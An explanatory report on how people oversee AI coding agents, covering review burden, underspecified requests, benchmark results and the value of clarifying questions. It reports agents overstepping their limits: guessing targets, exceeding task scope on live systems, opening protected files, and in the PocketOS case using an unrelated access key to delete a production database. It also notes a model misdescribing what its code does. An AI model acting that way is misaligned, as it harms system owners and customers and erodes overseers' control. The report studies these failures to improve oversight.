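# Human oversight of AI coding agents: clarifying questions, review burden and code debt

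## Coding agents and the points at which people oversee them

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly choosing an action, such as editing a file or running a command, and reading the result. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text, including computer code. Earlier AI tools for programmers completed the line a person was typing. An agent takes a request in ordinary English, works on it for minutes or hours, and returns a finished change that may involve many files. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples.

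People still decide what the software should do and whether to accept an agent's changes. This arrangement has three problems. Agents tend to guess when a request is unclear, a recorded approval doesn't guarantee that anyone checked their changes carefully, and some of the code that reviewers accept is faulty, or works but makes later changes harder.

### One small change, from request to release

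Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of €50 or more, but a customer complains that she paid for delivery on an order of exactly €50. A line in the shop's software waives the fee when the total is "more than 50" instead of "50 or more". The fix adds a single character, but getting it into the live shop takes several steps, each with a name.

The shop's code sits in a repository, a folder that holds the program's files and a record of every earlier version. Before changing anything, the programmer who picks up the complaint makes a separate working copy, called a branch, so that a half-finished repair can't disturb anyone else. She finds the line and corrects it. Then she writes a test, a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the right answer. Her test places an imaginary order for exactly €50 and checks that the delivery fee is zero. The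 shop may have thousands of older tests, and she runs those too, because a repair in one place often breaks something in another. She saves the work as a commit, an entry in the repository's history that records which lines changed, who changed them and why. If the repair turns out badly, the team can go back to the previous version.

Nothing has changed for customers yet. The programmer now opens a pull request, a proposal to add her changes to the team's shared code. It shows the old lines against the new ones in a view called a diff (some companies use that word for the whole proposal). In code review, a colleague reads the proposal and judges it. He might point out that she missed a second place where the checkout page makes the same comparison. She corrects that too, he approves, and one of them merges the pull request, which adds her changes to the shared code. With the next release,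 the shop's servers start running the new version, and the customer's next €50 order ships free.

### The agent's loop

An agent can do everything the programmer did in that story. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied pull requests that agents had written on their own on GitHub, a website where many teams keep their repositories.

A coding agent runs in a loop. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, a guide for Codex users, the software calls the model, performs the actions indicated by the model's output, and continues until the task is complete or the user cancels. This software is the harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, controls what information it receives, and determines when it must stop for a person.

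In the delivery fee example, the harness might start by sending the model the request and a list of available tools. The model proposes searching the repository for "delivery fee". The harness runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model reads on its next turn. The model proposes opening one of the files, then changing a line in it, then running the tests. If two tests fail, the harness sends the failure messages back to the model, which proposes another edit. The loop continues until the model writes a closing summary instead of proposing another action, and the harness stops.

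The model produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions, such as editing a file. So the harness, or the computer system around it, has to enforce any firm limit on what an agent may do. The effect of a plain English instruction, such as "do not touch the payment code", depends on how reliably the model follows it.

A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. OpenAI explains that when a long task approaches this limit, Codex may compact the record of the work, summarising what is relevant and discarding details that seem less so. This lets a run continue over many steps, but a condition someone mentioned early on could, in principle, be lost before the agent reaches the work it applies to.

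People use the loop in two ways. In an interactive run, a person watches the agent's actions, answers its questions and interrupts when the work heads in the wrong direction. In a background run, the person hands over the task and leaves. Codex, for instance, can copy a repository to an isolated machine in the cloud and work on several tasks there at once, or start a recurring job on a schedule. The boundary between the two is loose, since a user can correct or pause a long run. But in a background run there may be nobody around to answer a question, and the agent must then either wait or go on without an answer.

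How much work agents should do unattended depends a lot on the task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of its own agents from November 2026. The agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a model after training. An average across both kinds of work would not accurately describe performance on either.

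### Five points at which a person can steer or check

**The request** is the easiest place to prevent a mistake, because no work exists yet. OpenAI's *Best practices*, another guide to Codex, recommends stating the goal, the context (which files or error messages matter), the constraints, and what must be true when the task is done. For the delivery fee, the last of these could be "an order of exactly €50 ships free, and all existing tests pass". A good request keeps the agent from working towards the wrong goal. Writing one takes a few minutes, but knowing what to include is harder, since nobody can write down a condition they haven't thought of. Teams save some of the effort by keeping standing instructions in a file, commonly AGENTS.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session. The guide recommends a short, accurate file over a long one full of vague rules.

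Some harnesses can also stop the agent from editing until it has produced **a plan**. In Codex's plan mode, the agent reads the code, asks clarifying questions and says what it intends to do. OpenAI recommends this mode for tasks that are complex, ambiguous or hard to describe. A plan exposes errors of scope and approach. If the agent proposes to rebuild the shop's whole pricing system to correct one comparison, a reader can see that in seconds, whereas finding it in the finished code would take far longer. Planning delays the work and adds some reading. Plans are also short, so they leave out small decisions, some of which later prove important. The code may also depart from the plan if the agent runs into something unexpected.

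**The permission prompt** applies to individual actions. Before certain kinds of action, the harness displays the command and waits for a person to allow or refuse it. In Codex, the approval mode determines when the harness asks for permission, and the sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, determines which files the agent can read or change at all. A prompt can stop an action that is dangerous in itself, such as deleting a folder or sending data to an outside address. It is nearly useless against a misunderstanding, because an agent that has misread the request still opens, edits and tests files as usual, and each step looks fine on its own.

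Approval prompts interrupt people, and a person who faces dozens of them may start approving by reflex. OpenAI advises newcomers to keep permissions tight and loosen them only for trusted repositories. Its list of common mistakes includes both giving the agent full permission too early and watching it step by step. Both warnings are reasonable, and following them moves much of the checking towards the end of the work.

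The last point of oversight before a change reaches colleagues and customers is **the review before merging**, where a person can judge the actual change rather than a description of it. Review can catch faulty logic, a security hole, a forgotten case, or an edit that nobody requested. Larger changes need more skilled attention, which is one reason OpenAI advises splitting work into smaller tasks. Automatic checks can do part of the work. Google DeepMind (2025) built CodeMender, an agent that repairs security weaknesses and sends a repair to a human reviewer only after automatic checks validate that it fixes the root cause and breaks nothing else. Such checks cannot establish what the person who made the request wanted, and a reviewer who did not write the request may not know either. Missing lines are also harder for a reviewer to notice than wrong ones.

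**Monitoring after release** means tracking error counts, response times, payments and complaints while the software is in use. It can reveal problems that no one foresaw, because customers use software in ways that tests don't cover. But by the time monitoring detects a fault, it has already reached someone. Teams limit the damage by releasing to a small share of customers first and keeping the previous version ready. Restoring that version can take minutes, but recovering money already paid out or private data that has leaked may be impossible. Monitoring also finds only what someone thought to measure. It rarely detects code debt (weaknesses that make later changes slower or riskier), because code with these weaknesses usually runs normally.

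People can use lessons from the later checks to improve the earlier ones. When Codex makes the same mistake twice, OpenAI suggests asking it for a retrospective and adding the lesson to the standing instructions, so that it applies to future requests.

### How much of the code agents now write

All five points take human time, and a very large amount of code now passes through them at the companies that build the models. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, which Infobae reported on in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). In June, Claude's share of newly merged production code was just over 80%, according to Ghosh (2026) in *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude*. The September figure covers only one month's contributions,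 and a repository also holds years of older code. Some headlines wrongly applied the figure to all of Claude's code, including LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

Anthropic also disclosed that in the third quarter of 2026, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. This bears more directly on oversight than the first figure because it indicates how much more code there is to check. It is a bad measure of the code's value, since a long solution is often worse than a short one.

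Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers a model from that month, also found that AI is automating some components of AI research "but humans remain involved".

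Anthropic's 90% measures who wrote the code, while Google DeepMind's 88% measures how often a person had to take part, so the two figures do not show that the companies disagree. Both numbers could be high in the same company, and at Google they probably are. *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026) cites Google's statement from April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new production code, with engineers approving it. Anthropic's figures show a similar gap between writing and directing. In September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), the company put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26%. Models now write most of the code at these companies, but people still do much of the directing, though the 88% figure alone does not show whether a given person shaped the change from the start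 or stepped in once near the end.

### The missing refund rule

Suppose the manager of the same shop now asks an agent to "let customers cancel orders". The request is clear English, and any programmer would know roughly where to begin, but it leaves open who gets a refund. A customer who cancels a minute after paying presumably does. It is less clear whether a customer should get one if their parcel left the warehouse that morning, or if they paid half the price with a gift voucher. The request also doesn't specify whether the delivery fee is refunded.

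The agent could ask which refund rule to use, but suppose it guesses and picks the simplest one, a full refund to the customer's card for any order that has not yet arrived. It builds the cancel button, the confirmation email and the payment step, and writes tests that check for this rule. The tests pass because they assume the same rule as the code.

Whoever reviews the pull request now has to find the agent's guess without knowing that it is there, although the manager could have answered the question in ten seconds. The change may run to several hundred lines. The refund rule takes up only one or two of them, and they contain no programming error. To object, the reviewer has to know the shop's policy, or realise that the shop never set one and that the agent filled the gap.

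If the reviewer misses it, the rule goes live. Some customers cancel while the parcel is on its way, and keep both the goods and the money. If the shop never intended this, the rule is a defect (a fault that makes the software behave wrongly), and monitoring may reveal it once the refund total rises. But if the rule suits the shop well enough for now, and the agent has written it separately in the payment step, the email and the monthly accounts, nothing looks wrong until the shop changes its policy a year later and a programmer updates only two of the three places.

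## What a coding request leaves unsaid

A request is underspecified when information the agent needs to do what the person wants is missing, vague or contradictory. For example, "Let customers cancel orders" leaves out the refund rule. Almost every request leaves something out, because specifying every detail would amount to writing the program. Most of these gaps are harmless, but a few cause serious problems.

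### Kinds of gap

Missing information is the simplest case, because the request contains no answer. An ambiguous request contains an answer that can reasonably be read in more than one way. If the shop's manager writes "remove inactive customers from the mailing list", she may mean people who closed their accounts or people who haven't bought anything for a year. A contradictory request contains demands that can't all be met, such as "store each customer's phone number, but don't change the database" when the database has no place for phone numbers. A request can also contradict the standing instructions in AGENTS.md, which the manager may never have read. An agent that goes ahead anyway has to drop one of the demands, and may not mention which.

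Gaps also differ in what is missing, which can be the request's goal, its context or its constraints (the limits on what the agent may do). "Look into the slow checkout page" leaves the goal unclear, because the manager could want a written diagnosis or a repair. "Update the prices from the supplier's spreadsheet" lacks context if the folder holds three spreadsheets. "Test the new confirmation email" leaves out the constraint that test messages must never reach real customers.

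For oversight, it matters most whether the agent can work out a missing detail itself or needs a person to supply it. Suppose the manager asks for a German version of the confirmation email. The agent can find where the shop keeps its email texts by reading the code, so asking her would waste her time. It also has to choose between the formal and the informal German word for "you". Any existing German pages probably show which one the shop uses, but if there are none, only a person can decide. The code can also mislead the agent. An abandoned refund rule from three years ago looks much like a current one, so an agent that finds it may treat the question as settled when it isn't.

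### The details that help most

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 718 opening requests that developers had typed to coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer described the problem and added little else, perhaps a link or a date. Only 7% of task descriptions are as sparse in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two widely used benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) built from bug reports and feature requests in public software projects.

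The team took 381 tasks from these benchmarks and wrote several versions of each, changing how much the request revealed but keeping the code and the correct solution the same. Each agent received one message and had to finish alone. Seven models' average solve rate was 6.4 percentage points lower when requests were as sparse as real ones. The team then retested four of the models, removing one type of detail at a time to find out which mattered.

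For bug fixes, the most useful detail was the desired behaviour. "The total is wrong when a customer uses two vouchers" describes a fault, but it doesn't say whether the second voucher should apply to the full price or to what remains after the first. Without the desired behaviour, the share of bugs the models fixed fell from about 54% to 46%. Steps for reproducing the fault, details of the computer system and incidental information together made a difference of only 1.8 percentage points, probably because an agent can run the code and find the failure itself.

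For new features, the detail that helped was the reason for wanting them. Removing it lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 7.1 points while the other three models lost between 1.8 and 2.8, which could be chance. Kim and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the fact that feature requests already describe the behaviour the person wants. Casual or formal wording made no consistent difference.

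The four models still fixed about 85% as many bugs without knowing the desired behaviour as they did when they knew it, so they must have worked out a good deal from the code. This is easier in public projects than it would be in most companies' code, because public projects often have documentation and tests that show what the software should do. A shop's refund policy, for example, may appear nowhere in its repository. The experiment also left out the strongest models of the time, and it does not measure how much asking questions would have helped, because nobody could answer them.

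### What each kind of gap does to the work

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares gaps in goals, context and constraints on the same tasks. It adapts 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks. Seven involve repairing software, and others include merging a pull request, setting up a web server, transcribing audio and scheduling meetings, so the results are about agents doing computer work in general more than coding.

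For each of 48 tasks, the team wrote one full request and six incomplete versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. No version was contradictory. They ran every version three times on each pairing of five models with four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. Each run had a five-minute limit, and nobody replied if the agent asked a question. A program then checked whether the agent had produced the required result by the required steps (completion) and whether it had stayed within the rules (compliance). Success required both. The program always applied the rules of the full version, even when the agent had never seen them.

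| Information in the request | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Tokens per run (thousands) | Asked a question | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106.9 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126.7 | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119.5 | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181.1 | 11.7% | 34.4% |
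| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166.0 | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125.9 | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138.1 | 4.9% | 3.2% |

(A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and the number of tokens is a rough guide to what a run costs.)

Agents completed far fewer tasks when the goal was unclear. In one task, the full request tells the agent to count the lines in a file. The ambiguous version says "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file", and the version with no goal gives only the file's location and a list of things to avoid. Nobody could reliably complete the version with no goal, so the right response is to ask. Runs that stopped to ask usually counted as incomplete, so sensible behaviour explains part of the drop, but not all of it. When the GLM-5.3 model ran in the Codex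 harness, 112 of 141 runs without a goal ended with the task unfinished and no rule broken. The agent asked for information in 55 of those 112 runs and didn't ask in the other 57.

When the goal was ambiguous, agents often succeeded on one attempt and failed on another. Of all combinations of task, model and harness, 39.7% succeeded at least once in three tries, but only 10.8% succeeded all three times. With full information, the figures were 85.0% and 67.0%. A manager who gets one good result from an ambiguous request therefore has little reason to expect the same result next time.

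Token use rose by about 69% when the context was ambiguous, and Huang and colleagues suggest that agents used the extra tokens to find and compare possible sources. Their closer look at GLM-5.3 in Codex fits this explanation, since the agent consulted misleading sources in 75.3% of runs with ambiguous context, against 1.2% with full information. Success still fell to 27.8%, so the agent's searching did not make up for not being told which file to use.

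Success on clear tasks did not predict success on unclear ones. Of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the two highest success rates with full information and the two lowest across the six incomplete versions. Changing the harness also affected success, but the direction varied by model. Switching from one harness, OpenClaw, to another, NullClaw, raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on incomplete requests by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

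### Breaking a rule nobody stated

The last row of the table shows that when the constraints were missing, agents completed 77.5% of runs, slightly more than with full information. But compliance fell to 4.7%, and no run succeeded because every completed run broke at least one constraint.

It is hard to hold the score of zero against the agents, because it is weak evidence about their judgement. In one task, about scheduling a customer meeting, the full request forbids opening certain protected files, and the descriptions of the tools that open them include warnings that the contents are private and unnecessary. The version with missing constraints omits the prohibition and the warnings. It also tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", which encourages it to open the protected files. A human assistant would probably have opened them too. The instructions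 for writing these versions allowed such encouragement, so other tasks may well contain it.

The versions with ambiguous constraints are a somewhat fairer test. In the same scheduling task, the agent is still told not to retrieve clearly secret material, but the tool's description presents the protected file as something "used to complete the final submission". Compliance across these versions was 46.6%, and agents asked a question in only 5.8% of runs. A cautious person might have checked what the file contained before opening it, but nothing in the description suggests a secret.

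An agent deserves blame for breaking an unstated rule only if a careful newcomer would have suspected the rule. A programmer shouldn't need to be told not to send a test email to ten thousand customers, but a newcomer can't guess that a company has put one particular folder off limits. AM-Bench removes the clues that would let an agent suspect a rule, so it cannot measure how well agents follow rules they should recognize without being told.

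The practical lesson holds despite this objection, because the shop's owner suffers the same leak whether or not the agent was to blame. Agents complied in 98.7% of runs when the rules were written down, but they did not work the rules out for themselves when someone removed them. Huang and colleagues advise users to state permitted actions and data access first, then the result they want, then the inputs. That order seems right for anyone with little time to write, because work often stops when the goal is missing but continues to a finished result that looks fine when a rule is missing.

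### What the agents' questions could have recovered

Since nobody answered the agents' questions, the team estimated what answers would have been worth. They left the result unchanged for every run in which the agent asked nothing. For every run with a question, they substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of the same task. In symbols, let J be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, let C be 1 if it contained a question and 0 if it didn't, and let F be the share of the three matching full-information runs that succeeded. Then:

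estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

Averaging this over all runs gives the last column of the table. Answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing. The 3.2% is the product of two rates: agents asked in 4.9% of the runs with missing constraints, and the matching runs with full information succeeded 64.8% of the time (0.049 × 0.648 ≈ 0.032).

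So questions would have been useful, but agents hardly ever asked about missing constraints. Of the failures that full information would have prevented, agents' questions addressed 37.0% when the goal was missing and 4.2% when constraints were missing. An agent without a goal soon runs out of things to do and so has a reason to ask, but one without stated constraints can finish the task without noticing a gap, much as the shop's agent did with the refund rule.

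The estimate makes generous assumptions about the questions that agents asked. It treats each question as having brought back all the missing information, even if the agent asked about only one detail. It also ignores any rules the agent broke before asking, and the burden on the person interrupted. It assigns no value to questions that agents should have asked but didn't.

### Guessing on live systems

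A reviewer can still catch an agent's wrong guess in a pull request. When an agent helps run software, which programmers call operations or DevOps work, its commands take effect at once, so there is no pause for review before it restarts a service, undoes a release or deletes old files.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built a benchmark called UnderSpecBench from 69 tasks of this sort, basing each on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool. They varied the wording of each request in three respects:

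- **Intent:** how clearly the request states the action, in four levels.
- **Target:** how precisely it identifies the thing to act on, in four levels. A precise request names one branch to delete, while a vague one might say "the old one" when several branches fit.
- **Blast radius:** how far a mistake would spread, in two levels, from a contained development system to a shared or live one.

That gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings per task and 2,208 requests in total. Within a task, the files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same. A program compared the state of the system before and after each run, and recorded whether the agent had acted on the wrong object or done more than the task required. Either counts as crossing a boundary.

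The headline result needs some care. The paper's abstract gives the share of runs that crossed at least one boundary as 55.8–67.8%, depending on the pairing of model and harness. The body of the paper gives the same range for "acted runs", meaning runs in which the agent did something instead of stopping. The detailed results show that the body is right. With Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model in Claude Code, for example, 21.4% of all runs were safe successes and 27.0% crossed a boundary. The agent therefore acted in 48.4% of runs, and 27.0 divided by 48.4 is 55.8%. Measured against all runs, the five pairings crossed a boundary between 27.0% and 46.3% of the time. (One column in the same results, for runs in which nothing happened, gives 66.9% for this pairing when only 51.6% of runs are left over, so it is best ignored.)

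Vague targets lowered success more than vague intent did. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that did exactly the right thing and no more fell from 67.9% when the request named a unique target to 8.6% when the description was vaguest. Vague intent reduced the share from 50.9% to 29.4%. A low success rate is unavoidable when agents guess among several branches that fit the description. It is more worrying that agents went ahead in 59.5% of the runs with the vaguest targets. Calling them careless is fairer here than in AM-Bench, because an agent that looked could see several candidates and no way to choose between them.

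Even when the target was uniquely named, nearly a third of the runs in which agents acted were not safe successes. Some of those requests were still vague about intent. But agents also tend to do more than the job requires, and a better description of the target won't prevent that.

Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would spread to a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). They asked more questions as the target became vaguer, though the models varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of its runs in Claude Code, while DeepSeek V4 asked in 1.7% of its runs in another harness, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives an agent something definite to ask about, such as which branch the user means, while danger alone does not. That seems plausible, but people often ask for confirmation before deleting something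 from a live system, even when they aren't missing any information.

Agents exceeded the scope of the task in 14.4% of runs on work such as sorting and closing bug reports, but in 77.2% of runs on infrastructure settings, where one change can affect many services.

The researchers did all these runs with confirmation prompts switched off. They describe their rates as a lower bound, but for agents that must ask permission, the rates seem more likely to be an upper bound, since a person who saw "delete branch payments-live" would stop at least some of the mistakes. The results apply best to unattended agents. They may also be out of date for the best models, because the researchers tested only five pairings, four of them with small models.

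### The PocketOS deletion

Ji and colleagues cite a real case of the problem at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, deleted the company's production database, the live store of its customers' bookings and records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post on X by Crane, the company's founder. According to the post, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a login detail that didn't match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access key, found one in an unrelated file and sent the delete command.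 PocketOS had created that key to manage web addresses, and Crane did not know that it could also delete storage. The volume held the live database and was deleted in nine seconds.

Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports an outage of more than 30 hours and says Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered. Crane's own post describes three months of bookings as gone, but it predates the recovery.

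The researchers say that the user meant the agent to work only on staging, but that the instruction did not enforce this limit. That is true but incomplete, because the agent appears to have had other relevant rules. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it quoted an instruction never to guess and another never to run destructive git commands (git is the program that records a repository's history) unless the user explicitly requested them. Crane says that these match Cursor's documented instructions and his company's own project rules. The second rule does not literally cover a storage volume, but a careful person would have understood its purpose. A model's later explanation of its actions is weak evidence of why it acted, so the quoted rules are more useful here than the apology around them.

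Nobody had told the agent that this volume served the live system. The agent later explained that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. In UnderSpecBench's terms, this is an uncertain target. The agent could have resolved it by looking up what the volume was connected to or by asking Crane. The agent was missing context, but the constraint was at least partly written down.

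Crane also blamed Railway, because its system carried out the command without any confirmation. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that the key gave access to the whole account and that the deletion ran immediately. They disagree about whether PocketOS could have avoided this. Crane wrote that every Railway key carried full powers, while Abdelwahab says that narrower keys existed but that the process for creating a key did not make the choice obvious. Railway has since changed its system so that a deletion ordered through a key waits 48 hours before becoming final, as deletions from its website already did. An agent that makes the same guess today would still take the service down, but the service's owner would have two days to undo the deletion.

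## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

At PocketOS, asking Crane before the deletion would have been worth almost any interruption. But an agent that asked about every gap in a request would take up as much of a person's time as doing the work by hand, so it needs a way to tell which questions are worth asking.

A simple rule compares two costs. The agent should ask when

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of the question

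Suppose the shop's agent estimates a 30% chance that it has picked the wrong refund rule. Fixing the rule later would take 40 minutes, and the manager needs 3 minutes to read and answer a question. Guessing would lead to an average of 0.3 × 40 = 12 minutes of rework, so the agent should ask. If the rule sits in a single line that takes 5 minutes to change, the average falls to 1.5 minutes and the agent should proceed without asking. At a 30% chance of error, asking saves time on average only if the fix would take more than 10 minutes.

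The agent is equally unsure in both cases, so an instruction such as "ask whenever you are less than 80% confident" would get one of them wrong. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, make this point for a more general version of the rule, which they trace to decision theory of the 1960s. Their agent lists what the user might mean, gives each possibility a probability, and estimates how well its best action would turn out. Then it imagines each possible answer to a question and estimates how well its best action would turn out after hearing it:

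net value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result now − cost of asking

In the first refund example, that is 0 − (−12) − 3 = 9 minutes saved. The general version also covers answers that settle only part of the agent's uncertainty. However unsure the agent is, a question is worth nothing if every possible answer would lead it to do the same thing. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, none of which involved code, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 settings.

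Neither version helps when the agent hasn't noticed a gap, such as the unclear constraints in AM-Bench. Huang and colleagues estimated that answers would recover little there.

### How circumstances change the calculation

**Irreversible actions** make a wrong guess so damaging that even a small chance of error justifies a question. The PocketOS outage lasted 1,800 minutes, so even without counting the customers' trouble, a 3-minute question was worth asking if the chance of a wrong guess was above 1 in 600. A company can also limit the damage, as Railway did by delaying deletions, so that fewer commands need a question first.

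**Errors that go unnoticed** matter more than the simple rule suggests, because rework takes only 5 minutes if somebody spots the mistake straight away. Suppose reviewers catch three out of four wrong refund rules, at 5 minutes each, and the rest reach customers and take the shop five hours each in refunds and apologies. A wrong guess then takes 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 300 ≈ 79 minutes to fix on average. With a 30% chance of error, guessing loses almost 24 minutes on average, so the agent should have asked, even though the simple rule favored carrying on. The numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on them, because asking becomes the better choice once review misses more than about 1 in 60 wrong guesses.

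When the agent guesses instead of asking, the manager saves three minutes, but the problems caused by a wrong guess tend to fall on the reviewer, the customers or the programmer who works on the code next year. A manager who finds questions annoying may therefore prefer an agent that asks too little.

**Slow replies** make a question less worthwhile only to the extent that they leave the agent idle. If the manager is away for two hours and the agent has half an hour of other work, the cancel button arrives up to 90 minutes later than it could have. For a feature planned for next week, this hardly matters. But if the shop considers each minute of delay as bad as losing a tenth of a minute of the manager's time, a 90-minute delay adds the equivalent of 9 minutes to the 3-minute question, and asking and guessing are equally good in the 40-minute example.

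In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model an agent that can search existing records for a missing fact, do work that doesn't depend on it, or send a question to a person who is available only some of the time. They prove that it can be best for an agent with plenty of other work to ask first, because the answer can arrive while it does that work. An agent with nothing else to do should sometimes search first, since it would otherwise just wait. In one of their examples, the person is available half the time and there is an even chance that the records hold the answer. Giving the agent one more unit of other work raises the chance that the person ends up answering from 50% to 75%. A low number of questions is therefore poor evidence that an agent uses people's time well.

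An agent can also keep searching after it has asked, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. For an agent with no other work left, another search is worthwhile when

chance that the search succeeds × (cost of an answer + cost of the expected wait) > cost of the search

If an answer counts as 1 unit of burden, the expected wait as 2 and a search as 0.1, the agent should keep searching until the chance that the next search succeeds drops below about 3%.

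Answers also lose value as the work proceeds. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of actions. On short tasks with software tools, agents that learned the goal at the 10% mark succeeded at least once in three tries on 78% of tasks. At the 70% mark the figure was 39%, no better than never learning it (40%). Late answers were more useful in code repair, where agents succeeded on 86% of tasks when they learned the goal early, 71% when they learned it at the 90% mark and 46% when they never learned it. However, the number of wasted actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4 when the goal came late. Late answers about inputs and constraints also beat no answer in code repair, contrary to the abstract's claim that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. The exact percentages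 are only a rough guide, because there were only 18 versions of the code repair tasks and the models date from late 2025.

**Several agents running at once** may need answers from the same person. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one agent building a sales report needs to know which time zone defines a business day, while another building a checkout needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Whichever question the person answers first, the other agent waits longer, so the delay to other agents counts against asking a question.

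No fixed ranking of the questions solves this. In one example, the person should answer an urgent agent A before agent B when only those two are waiting. Once agent C joins with a question that only a person can answer, B should go first, because A will probably find its own answer in the records and leave the person free for C. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, a policy that accounted for such effects cut total costs by 18–31% on average compared with three simple rules, such as always asking. It mostly had agents search more and ask less when the person was busy. The model leaves out guessing, so it can help an agent choose between asking and searching, but not between asking and guessing.

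Developers can also use the harness to tell the agent how valuable a person's time is. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that a supervisor was in the session waiting to answer questions or that the user was a busy executive. The agent reached 64.9% of the checkpoints in its tasks when told about the supervisor, compared with 56% when told about the executive, but it gained less from each question in the supervisor condition.

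### What asking added on paid software jobs

The calculation shows when a question should be worth asking, but whether coding agents can ask good ones has to be tested. The most direct evidence comes from *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks based on real jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Each job had paid at least $4,000. The researchers kept jobs that they could reproduce without the client's accounts and check with automatic tests, and they replaced the client's data with invented records.

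Each task begins with an incomplete request and a folder of files. The coding agent inspects the files and questions a simulated client, a language model that has the complete requirements. The agent can ask any number of questions, but it can't write code until it has finished asking. Asking for the full specification doesn't work, because the client replies by asking which part the agent wants to discuss.

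The team then freezes the conversation and starts two separate runs from it. In one, the agent builds the software and passes a task only if the software passes every acceptance test. In the other, the agent answers questions about what the client wants. There are 512 questions across the 100 tasks, and partial answers get half credit. The runs are separate because a question such as "Which cancellations qualify for a refund?" would alert the agent to a rule it had missed.

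To measure what asking contributed, the team ran two of the cheaper models under three conditions:

| Model | Information | Tasks passed | Individual requirements met | Understanding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No questions allowed | 6% | 37.5% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | After asking | 49% | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Complete requirements | 75% | 93.2% | 93.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | No questions allowed | 5% | 36.0% | 35.1% |
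| GLM-5.3 Flash | After asking | 39% | 77.8% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Complete requirements | 71% | 91.1% | 96.2% |

Asking clarifying questions closed 62% of the performance gap between working without questions and working from complete requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The team compared all nine models only after they had asked questions. In that comparison, GPT-6 Astra passed the most tasks (67%), followed by Claude Opus 5 (63%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (60%).

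The jump from 6% to 49% is partly a product of the scoring. One unmet requirement fails a whole task, and the tests require the software to accept particular inputs and return particular outputs. An agent that couldn't ask had little chance of guessing these details, though a real client might have accepted a different format. The share of individual requirements met is a fairer measure of how much the answers helped, and it still rose by a large amount, from 37.5% to 82.7%.

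The agents stopped asking questions too soon. When they started coding, they had fully drawn out only 34–54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, the models sometimes got it wrong. They later described 3–6% of these requirements incorrectly, and in other cases they described a requirement correctly but built something else. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, wrote that its program should reject badly formed data, but its code turned one kind of bad data into a valid empty list.

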